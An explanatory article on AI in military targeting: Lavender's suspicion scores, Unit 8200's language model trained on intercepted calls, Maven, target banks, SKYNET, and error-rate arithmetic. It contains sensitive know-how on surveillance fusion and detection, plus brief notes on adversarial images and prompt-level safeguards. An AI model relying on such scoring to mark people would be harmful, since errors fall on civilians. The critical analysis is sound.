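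A wrong label in training data can raise the scores of thousands of people whom nobody labelled, whereas a wrong name on a handwritten list endangers one man and the people around him. The label can do further damage if the software also scores people on their contact with known members. If officers mistakenly record a shopkeeper as a member, his suppliers and cousins gain points for phoning him, and some may cross the threshold. If the military then adds those people to the training data as members, the people they phone would gain points as well.

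The threshold could change from day to day. B. said that when the supply of targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders were shouting for more targets. He said 37,000 was the peak of a number that changed constantly, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the broader definition included police officers and civil defence staff, and he thought bombing them was a waste.

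Thirty-seven thousand people are about 1.6% of Gaza's population. Lowering the threshold enough to include another 0.5% would add 11,500 names without any new information about them. The peak figure is also 7,000 to 12,000 higher than pre-war estimates of Hamas's military wing, which suggests that the list was not confined to the best-supported cases. The gap can't be read as a count of mistakes, because the estimates were rough and Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

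The sources said the army approved sweeping use of the list about two weeks into the war, after checking a few hundred names and finding 90% of them correct. The definition, the labels and the first threshold were already in place by then. An officer who later reviewed a name could reject it, but other people had decided how many names were in his queue.

### Why resembling a fighter is different from being one

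A classifier finds patterns that fighters' records have in common, but other people's records can show the same patterns for reasons unrelated to fighting. If the data includes Samir's SIM cards but not his repair shop, no amount of training can distinguish him from a courier who changes cards to avoid interception.

How much a match reveals depends partly on how specific the features are. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses three attributes: being of fighting age, being male, and being connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a teacher's brother could meet all three. In the post's view, killing someone on that output alone would be reckless and criminal, but it adds that Lavender's actual parameters are unknown. A record of weapons training is stronger evidence than a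 man's age, but most of the data an intelligence service can collect on a whole population is of the weaker kind.

The category of operative is also less clear than a score suggests. One of Abraham's sources asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without being paid, or someone who used to belong and has left. A model reproduces whatever answer was used to label its training data, and old call records may keep a former member's score high long after he has quit. Human Rights Watch objects that such a system creates suspicion out of lawful behaviour, when the law of war presumes that people are civilians.

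B. defended the machine on other grounds, saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He has a point, because a model scores identical files the same way and a grieving analyst may not. But this consistency applies only to the scoring. The people who decided that a rescue worker was an operative, and who lowered the threshold when targets ran short, worked under the same grief and pressure as the soldier B. distrusted.

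### Language models trained on intercepted speech

Lavender, as its users described it, gives a person a numerical score, while the next systems reported from Unit 8200 work with what people say. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 +972 Magazine investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, described a large language model trained on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. Such a model learns to predict text by training on large amounts of it, and can then summarise documents or answer questions. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed, and one said its training data came to 100 billion words. The military was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether it had gone into use.

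Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, spoke about it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, so the evidence for its existence isn't limited to unnamed sources. He said the military decided to build its own model because commercial ones handled the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the dialects people speak at home. After October 2023, reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined the effort. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same investigation, reports that the model was trained on Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

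Here the intercepted calls serve as training data for a language model, which requires examples of ordinary speech as well as the records of known fighters. A security source said that even a call telling someone to come outside a school was "gold" for training. People under no suspicion therefore help build a tool that may later help establish suspicion against them or others.

Officers could then ask the finished model about a particular person. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said such a tool might tell an officer whether two people had ever met. He also warned that language models sometimes produce answers that make no sense. An invented meeting could do more harm than an inflated score, because it looks like a fact. The model's answers also lack a visible threshold. An officer who asks "What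 links this man to Hamas?" suggests the kind of answer he wants, and his wording may affect the result as much as a cut-off would.

Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models in the West Bank. Two sources said these models search intercepted material for Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking", and said the army had tried to predict who might throw stones during raids. A man who tells his brother on the phone that he would like to kill the soldiers who searched his house may be planning an attack or just furious. The models reportedly lead to arrests rather than bombings, and the intelligence sources worried more about how many arrests they made possible than about their accuracy. The military said only that professionals use its technological tools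 in a rigorous process meant to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. According to Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026), the film protects the identities of 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures who describe how the army combined surveillance of Gaza's entire telecommunications network with AI to pick people for assassination. Arab News' *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reported that the military rejected the testimony. Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so some of the 24 may be people he had interviewed before.

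*The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm* (Ben Kimon, 2026), a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet, quotes unnamed Israeli security officials who also responded to the film's claims about software. They said that the military does use various algorithms for "incrimination", its term for establishing that someone is a legitimate target, and insisted that at least two people handle every target before an attack. In a 2024 statement to +972 Magazine, the military likewise called its systems "auxiliary tools" that help officers to incriminate targets, but denied using AI to do the incriminating.

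## How does software pick out buildings, vehicles and sites?

The search for a tank usually starts with images because, unlike a person, a tank can't be traced through phone records or relatives. Object detection, a branch of computer vision, locates things in an image and assigns each one to a category. It works best on objects with a distinctive shape. Buildings are harder to classify, because a warehouse that stores rockets can have the same roof as one that stores flour.

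### Boxes, classes and confidence

To build a detector, engineers collect single images, called frames, from drone video or satellite cameras. People draw a box around every tank, truck or launcher in each frame and label it. Training works as it does for a suspicion score, except that the program learns to reproduce the hand-drawn boxes as well as the labels. For each object it finds in a new image, the detector outputs a box marking the object's position, a class such as "truck", and a confidence value between 0 and 1.

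Engineers score the software's box by dividing the area it shares with the hand-drawn box by the total area the two cover. If each covers 40 square metres and they share 30, the total is 50 and the score is 0.6. Under a common test, a detection is correct if this score is at least 0.5 and the class is right. A box can therefore be a couple of metres off and still pass, which matters little for a convoy in open country but more for a van parked against a house.

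Operators also choose a confidence cut-off, as they do for suspicion scores. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more of the real tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks.

Recognition software is trained on images of the objects it should find and of objects it should ignore, such as tractors. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery for the US government, and argues that computer vision has proved itself in two tasks. Change detection compares a new image with an older one of the same place and marks the differences, and persistent monitoring follows an object from one image to the next. Either can draw an analyst's attention to a building.

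### When the new picture differs from the old ones

If a detector gives many objects a confidence of 0.9, engineers can check whether about nine in ten of those detections are right. The result holds only for images similar to the ones they checked. Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a detector trained on one angle of a missile. When engineers gave it another angle, it was right only 25% of the time, with a confidence of about 90%. Military.com's *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* recounts this case and a well-known civilian one, in which a program identified an apple correctly until researchers stuck a piece of paper labeled "iPod" on it, and the program classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

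Snow, dust or a low sun can change an image as much as a new viewing angle does. The enemy also changes how a site looks on purpose, for example by hanging nets over a launcher or putting out an inflatable tank. If a decoy has the right outline, the software can draw an accurate box around it, label it as the real object and give that label a high confidence score.

When few real images of an object exist, engineers can add synthetic ones to the training data. The US Air Force hired the company Kitware to do this for a programme called VIGILANT 2, by building 3D models of the objects and using them in training. The detector then depends on how accurately the models represent the real objects.

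Pierson warns that a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date, and complains that the Pentagon's approval process freezes models just when they need updating. Targeting also requires finer categories than general analysis, where "tank" is often enough. Pierson gives the example of distinguishing a Russian T-72 from the newer T-90, a difference that can have legal as well as military consequences. Both hulls are about seven metres long, or about 23 pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite images.

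### Joining detections to intercepts and old records

Fusion means combining reports from different sensors about the same object. A paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explains how this might work against a Russian army (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, 2026). Some Russian headquarters use satellite terminals that transmit in a particular radio band. If direction-finding equipment picks up such a signal, staff may send a drone to look at the spot. If the pictures confirm that it is a headquarters, staff add it to a list of priority targets.

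Radio signals are especially useful for finding units on the move, because a satellite image may arrive too late. But direction-finding gets less accurate with distance. An error of two degrees shifts the apparent source by about 175 metres at a range of 5 kilometres and by 700 metres at 20. In a village, that is enough to place the signal in the wrong farmyard. The enemy can also broadcast false signals, so Tollast and colleagues expect commanders to need pictures or radar images before striking a populated area.

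Once analysts or a program have decided that several reports concern the same place, they have to weigh the reports together. Suppose one farm compound in 21 is a headquarters, so the odds for any given compound are 1 to 20. The radio signal is five times as likely at a headquarters as at an ordinary farm, the trucks a detector marked in the yard are four times as likely, and an old intelligence report naming the compound is three times as likely. Multiplying the odds by 5, 4 and 3 gives 60 to 20, or a 75% chance that the compound is a headquarters.

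This calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent. If the old report was based on an earlier intercept of the same transmitter, it adds almost no new evidence, and the chance falls to 50%. Anyone using the target file needs to know where each item came from to judge whether the items are independent.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes collecting and correlating data as the first function of a military decision-support system. The inputs can include sensor reports, imagery, weather, briefing slides and social media. Software keeps the combined record up to date, and a target file is the part of that record about one place.

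### Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, approved a plan to use AI on drone video that the military had too few people to watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, a demonstration won Work over. It showed a model that a start-up had trained, for $120,000, to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

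The team sent its first algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. It had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but special forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them use it more effectively. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, as Kraus reports. Such software can help an analyst who checks every detection, but it is too unreliable to act on unchecked. By 2019 the military was using Maven's detections in live operations, including a raid in Syria where helicopters attacked a vehicle it had detected.

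Google supplied some of the early algorithms. After employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Another company maintained Google's algorithms for the military until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

Palantir's main contribution was the platform. Early users saw Maven's boxes inside the programs they already used to watch drone video. In Bateman and Manson's interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson recounts that Cukor wanted one digital map on which an officer could click a dot and get its coordinates, and that he had hoped Google would build it. Cukor took the idea to Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System.

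The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and the test went badly. Its first big operational use came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson says the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, and pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight. By May the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, with a time, an elevation and an approximate location. Officers avoided the word "target" because they didn't want to imply that the United States had joined the war.

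### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the output of the detection models in the wider Maven programme. The US military's Central Command fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. A yellow box on the screen marks each object that a model has detected.

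In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects one of these objects and the system lists weapons that could reach it, with the distance, time and fuel required. The user then picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Each transfer took time, but it also required someone to handle the information again. On the new platform, a user who accepts the label can turn a detection into a target nomination with one click.

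The public evidence on how often the labels are right is thin and mostly old. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reported that Brigadier General Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps gave the system a "C" in 2024. The corps was testing it every 90 days, with people standing over analysts as they judged whether an object marked as a tank really was one. In 2025 NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, partly because of better models (Defense One, 2025), but this figure measures speed rather than accuracy. Pierson calls the technology mature without giving error rates. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but supports this with figures on speed and staffing. The models have probably improved a great deal since 2024, but none of these figures shows by how much.

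The number of users is better documented. It rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From October, the Marine Corps told its units to give all authorised personnel an account (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Poland has now signed a contract for the system (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

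Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes the system's spread into supply, budgeting and unit readiness, so many of its new users may never select a target. Stanley says in the article that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked. An analyst who opens such an image sees what the software detected before making his or her own judgment.

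### British and Ukrainian systems

Ukraine's DELTA, the source of most of the labelled images in the country's military archive, also has a module called Target Hub for planning and directing fire. Like the Maven Smart System, DELTA puts the map and the means of attack on one platform. Ukraine developed it during a war against an army with tanks and artillery, which gives its detectors a constant supply of new examples from the battlefield where they are used.

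Britain is still building its equivalent. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the planned Digital Targeting Web as a set of connected systems, not a single platform. In one of its examples, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and software proposes the best weapon nearby. The British Army tried an early part of the web, ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project* reports that one component is Altra, software from the defence company Helsing that links reconnaissance, artillery and the company's own strike drones. Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* (2025) reports plans for a larger test in 2026 and a working web by 2027, at a cost of £1 billion.

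The UK government's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* announced the trials and promised a tenfold increase in the army's "lethality" over ten years. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* criticises the programme for a "dearth of outcome metrics". Tollast and colleagues point out that a drone could investigate something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with nobody in between. A system that worked this way would no longer be decision support.

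### The Gospel and target banks

Armies also compile target banks, which are collections of files on places they may want to attack, long before a war. Tollast and colleagues describe Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of these targets. They attribute the scale of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 to data gathered over decades.

The best-known Israeli tool for this work is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. Unlike Lavender, it marks buildings and other structures that the army says militants use, according to +972 Magazine. The Israeli military said in 2023 that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation, which is meant to match the analyst's own identification. The military hasn't disclosed how the software reaches its recommendations. Pierson, citing public reporting on Israeli operations more generally,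 says automated detection alerts analysts to signs such as movement near known military sites and changes at suspected ones.

A building becomes a target because of its use, which often depends on who is inside. If a file marks a house because a suspected fighter lives there, any mistake about him also makes the entry for the house wrong. The entry can also become outdated if he moves out or is killed, even though the building looks the same.

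A target bank can list a building that no longer has a military use even when the detector and the database both work as designed. In a hypothetical case, the armed group in Samir's town keeps rockets in a warehouse in 2021, and an analyst adds the building to the target bank on good evidence. In 2023 the group moves the rockets, and the owner rents the building to a clinic. The roof looks the same from above, so a program comparing images detects no change. Ambulances come and go, but a detector may class them as vans. When war starts in 2026, planners sort the bank by importance, and the warehouse is near the top because of what it held five years earlier.

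The date on the file may not show how old the evidence is. If a technician corrected the coordinates last month, the entry will look recent even though the latest evidence of the building's use is from 2021. A safer record would separately show when somebody last confirmed what the building was used for.

If 3% of the buildings in a target bank of 10,000 change use each year and nobody reviews the files for three years, about 870 files, or 8.7%, will be out of date. Reviewing all 10,000 once a year, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, roughly the working year of three analysts. Software that adds targets faster increases this work. Software could also reduce it by flagging visible changes, such as a new playground, or by listing files with no recent evidence, but somebody would still have to act on the flags.

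Outdated records caused disasters before armies used AI to identify targets. In 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it housed a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases that should have exposed the error didn't list the embassy at its current address. The embassy had moved there in 1996. Several people and offices had handled the target, but they couldn't find the mistake by checking the same outdated records.

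### What language models add

Much of a target file is text, and since about 2024 the Maven Smart System has included large language models to work on it. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes one tool that analyses documents users upload and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, formerly NGA's chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. With functions like these, an officer could have a model summarise fifty reports about a depot, rank the day's nominations by their importance to a plan, or draft the paragraph that justifies an attack. Manson says that language models are speeding up the steps around finding targets in images, but aren't finding the targets themselves.

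Reporters have linked Anthropic's Claude to Maven, including during the war with Iran. After a dispute over the terms of Claude's use, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove it from their military products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. By September 2026, the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, offered tools from OpenAI, xAI and Google. GenAI.mil is separate from Maven, so a model's presence there doesn't show that anyone uses it to prepare targets.

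General-purpose models can misread military language. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, gives the example of "destroy" in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. In targeting, the word means to damage a target so that it can't perform its main function for the rest of the mission. A model without special training may miss this meaning and still produce a plausible plan.

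A summary can also describe the contents of reports accurately but mislead readers about how trustworthy they are. NATO intelligence services grade a source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6, where F6 means that nobody can judge either. Suppose an F6 report on Samir's warehouse reads, "A neighbour heard that armed men may have used the building in spring", and a model condenses it to "Armed men have used the building". The summary omits the grade, the hearsay and the word "may", so the claim looks as certain as one based on clear video.

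The problem can get worse if an officer saves the summary in the target file. When a colleague later asks for everything known about the warehouse, the model may retrieve both the original report and the summary. Its answer could then cite two documents that agree, though both go back to one neighbour. This repeats the farm compound error, but it is harder to notice because the wording differs. Links to the original reports would help if the reader has time to open them. Pierson notes that little doctrine covers how a machine's uncertainty and errors carry over into finished intelligence.

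Some people in the Pentagon have tried adding safeguards to the prompt, such as an instruction to check that an answer doesn't escalate a conflict. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that they claimed this controlled errors rather well, and that the claim needs continual testing. A model told to double-check can catch a contradiction between a summary and its sources, but it can't restore a reliability grade that somebody removed before it received the report.

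## How many of those marked are wrongly marked?

An "error rate" for target software can mean three things. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the armed group whom the software marks. The miss rate is the share of real members whom it fails to mark. The false discovery rate is the share of people on the list who are not members. An officer deciding whether to act on a name needs this last rate most. Reports often give a percentage without saying which one it is, even though a system with a false positive rate of 1% can produce a list in which half the names are wrong.

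### How a 1% error rate can spoil a list

Suppose 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 30,000 of them belong to the armed group. A system finds 80% of the members and marks 1% of everyone else. Its list contains 24,000 members and 9,700 other people, so 29% of the names are wrong. If the group is smaller, the same system produces a worse list:

| Members in the population | Members on the list | Others on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
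|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 24,000 | 9,700 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 93% |

If b is the base rate, s the share of members the system finds and f the share of everyone else it marks, then:

share of the list that is wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + s × b)

An army that switches from looking for members in general to looking for commanders moves down the table, because commanders are rarer. The same happens during a long war, as members die, flee or quit. Software that was accurate enough in the first month can produce a much worse list in the twelfth, even if the program hasn't changed.

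People tend to overlook the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, illustrates this with breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Hospitals can check a positive result with a biopsy before operating.

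Collecting more data can cause a system to flag more innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks everyone against 1,000 indicators, such as having visited a certain place, and flags anybody who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, so the average innocent person matches five by coincidence, and the system flags about 226 innocent people in every million. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35, but the system flags people who match any 15.

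If the intelligence service doubles the number of indicators and leaves the threshold at 15, the same formula gives about 83,000 false alerts per million. Raising the threshold to 24 would reduce them to about 120 per million, but the system would miss any real member with 15 to 23 matches. People under closer watch also run a much higher risk of a false alert. Someone who lives near several suspicious places and matches an average of 7.5 of the original indicators by chance, instead of five, is about 45 times as likely to reach 15. Pollanen counts all matches equally and treats them as independent, which a trained classifier doesn't do, so these numbers can't be applied to a real system such as Lavender.

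### What Lavender's "10 percent" could mean

The 10% error rate reported for Lavender comes from a check of several hundred names by intelligence staff before the army approved sweeping use of the list. According to +972 Magazine, the staff drew a random sample from the list itself, so the 10% is a false discovery rate, the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. It can't be a false positive rate, because that would mean Lavender had marked a tenth of all Gazans outside the armed groups, or more than 200,000 people. The check couldn't measure how many members Lavender had missed.

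Ten percent of the list's reported peak of 37,000 names is 3,700 people. If the sample had 300 names, chance alone could put the true figure about 3.5 percentage points higher or lower, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The uncertainties about what the staff were checking are larger.

The magazine describes the test in two ways. In one, the staff checked whether people belonged to Hamas. In the other, the officer called B. said that 10% of the human targets weren't in Hamas's military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza. If the staff accepted police officers as correct results, more than 10% of the list was outside the military wing.

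Officers also moved the threshold, and the names just above a threshold are usually the least certain. Suppose 10% of the 27,000 names on a list are wrong, and lowering the threshold adds 10,000 names, 30% of which are wrong. The longer list has 5,700 wrong names, or about 15%, but an officer who relied on the original check would still believe the figure was 10%.

The staff presumably compared the names with intelligence files, which would have held some of the same calls and contacts that the software had used, so they could find only the mistakes that those files revealed. Anyone checking Samir this way would have found the SIM cards and the calls to a commander, and might well have recorded him as correctly marked.

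The length of the list is another reason for doubt. If 90% of the 37,000 people on it were operatives, Lavender had identified 33,300 of them, more than the pre-war estimates of Hamas's whole military wing. Fighters from Palestinian Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender missed almost no operatives.

+972 Magazine's sources said Lavender wrongly marked police and rescue workers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. B. said most errors arose because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

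In a reply quoted by Opinio Juris, the Israeli military said that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". If so, the 10% measures errors in the database before later checks, which may have removed some of them before anyone fired. Human Rights Watch could not document how far the military combined its digital tools with other intelligence. The 10% figure also comes from unnamed officers, and Cox, a former military lawyer commenting on the Opinio Juris post, urged extreme caution with such sources. The figure is best read as the army's own estimate, by its own definition, of the errors in the list on the day it was checked.

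### SKYNET

More detailed error rates exist for an American programme. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of leaked slides, dated June 2012, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The slides describe a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. The agency had the phones of seven known couriers and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. It ran its software on about 55 million phone identifiers it had seen in Pakistan that hadn't left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

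The software compared 80 features of how each phone was used and where it travelled, and ignored whether the phone had ever been in contact with a known courier. A second set of slides published by The Intercept lists behaviour that interested the agency, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back, repeated visits to certain places, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching the phone off often, and using it only to receive calls.

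The analysts tested the software by setting aside one of the seven couriers at a time, training it to distinguish the other six from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checking whether it could find the seventh. They assumed that none of the sampled phones belonged to couriers. A simple version measured how close each phone was to the couriers' average. With a threshold loose enough to find half the couriers, it also marked at least 20% of the ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this false positive rate to 0.18% while still missing half the couriers.

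The analysts then searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" to find more examples, and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these numbers added to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

With 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.008% would wrongly mark 4,400, and a rate of 0.18% would wrongly mark 99,000. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes George Danezis, a security professor at University College London, as saying that the higher rate would classify thousands of innocent people as terrorists. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the software found half of them, about 90% of the marked phones would be wrongly marked at the lower rate and more than 99% at the higher one.

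Patrick Ball, research director at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work "bad science". Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports his objection that there were too few known cases to train and test a model. With only seven couriers, each one changes the miss rate by about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be far from 50%. The lower false positive rate is also uncertain, because it amounts to eight phones in a test set of 100,000.

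Ball also warned that the results would be wildly optimistic if the agency had tested the model on the same records it used for training. The analysts avoided this problem with the seven couriers by holding each one out of training in turn, but the slides don't make clear whether the ordinary phones in the test had also been used for training. The analysts also chose the extra phone numbers used for training partly for their travel patterns, which the software measured too, so the lower error rate may partly reflect the analysts' own idea of how a courier travels.

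The agency had some evidence that the software did better than chance. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one. An agency that examines only the top 500 also doesn't have to deal with all 4,400 false alarms. But phones under surveillance don't necessarily belong to couriers, and the other 479 remain unexplained.

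One slide published by The Intercept names the highest scorer among people who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, probably Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied belonging to either. Reporters who cover militants have to travel to meet them, and may take precautions with their phones for the same reasons couriers do.

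Nobody has shown that SKYNET chose anyone for a drone strike. Popular Science notes that it is not known what the agency did with the results, and that it evidently didn't treat every match as a threat, because drone strikes in Pakistan had killed about 4,000 people in total. The Intercept's second set of slides lists the courier model as one of several kinds of analysis, and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that such a program selected targets alone. Its results more likely reached analysts and commanders alongside other intelligence, with doubt entering the process at several points.

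### Errors from one stage to the next

Errors accumulate across stages, as they do when an intelligence service joins records. A strike hits the intended person only if the name, the phone and the house are all correct. If each is 95% reliable and their errors are independent, that happens 86% of the time. If the list is 90% correct and three further steps are each 95% reliable, the figure is 77%.

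When three steps are each 95% accurate, overall accuracy is 85% if their errors never coincide and 95% if they always do. Whether the errors are independent therefore affects the total less than one might expect, but it greatly affects whether anyone notices a mistake. If the wrong phone has been attached to a man's name, his score, location and address may all come from that phone. They will agree with one another, and an analyst may take the agreement as confirmation.

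### Who counts the dead

To measure these errors, somebody has to find out who the victims were. The force that carried out the strike often can't reach the site, and it has an interest in the answer. Just Security refers to records in which American officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Suppose a strike campaign kills 100 people, and investigators confirm that 20 were fighters and 5 were civilians. The civilian share of the dead is 5% if the military counts the other 75 as fighters and 80% if it counts them as civilians.

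Independent counts also leave the civilian share of deaths uncertain. For American drone strikes in Pakistan between June 2004 and February 2015, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 2,438 to 3,942 deaths, including 416 to 959 civilians, so the civilian share could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. Even an exact figure wouldn't give the error rate of a target list, because the dead include bystanders who were never on it, and many people on it are never attacked.

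### How often people get it wrong

Human analysts make the same kinds of mistake without a suspicion score. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, the US military followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. It had received intelligence warnings of an attack using such a car, one of the most common in Kabul. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts suspected that a compound where he stopped was an Islamic State safe house, and they mistook what were probably water containers for explosives. A US missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

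The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. The analysts had also neglected the base rate. A bomber might well have driven a white Corolla and loaded heavy containers into it, but thousands of other people in Kabul might have done the same on any working day.

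*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Some resulted from a deliberate decision that the military gain outweighed the harm, but the vast majority were human errors in which the attackers failed to notice civilians or mistook them for fighters. Some of the forces involved conducted legal and policy reviews of every strike.

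These failures are strong evidence against treating human judgement as a safe alternative. They don't show whether people are better or worse than software, because there is no count of correct decisions to compare them with. Comparing the two would require giving analysts and software the same files, then establishing independently who was a fighter.

The amount of error also depends on policy. *Double Standards* (2021) attributes the fall in civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan mainly to a rule requiring "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians, and less to better drones. The date the rule took effect is uncertain, and militants may have changed their behaviour in the same period, so the size of the rule's effect is also uncertain. But a stricter standard would probably reduce civilian deaths to some extent.

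### Accepting errors in advance

If commanders can choose a stricter standard, they are partly responsible for the errors a looser one allows. The "intending to err" argument goes further. It was made about autonomous weapons that would recognise people by biometrics, but it applies just as well to a target list.

The argument starts from the fact, noted earlier, that whoever sets a threshold accepts some false matches in advance. Over thousands of attacks, the system is practically certain to kill some civilians by mistake, even if nobody can predict which ones. On this argument, commanders who choose to use it make those deaths part of how the system works, and so they kill civilians deliberately. The final premise draws on Augustine's idea that those who fight a just war must have the right intention. On this view, deliberately killing a few civilians can be wrong even if the alternative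 is to kill more by accident. An army therefore couldn't justify the system merely by showing that it saves lives overall.

The usual reply is that every method of war has a foreseeable error rate. Shells go astray, and Just Security notes that informants and the controllers who call in airstrikes can be wrong too. If knowing the error rate made the deaths deliberate, every commander who ordered an artillery barrage would intend to kill bystanders. Philosophers commonly distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee, and one test of whether an outcome is intended is whether the plan would fail without it. An air force whose target list is 10% wrong would do better with a perfect list, so the mistaken deaths are not part of its purpose.

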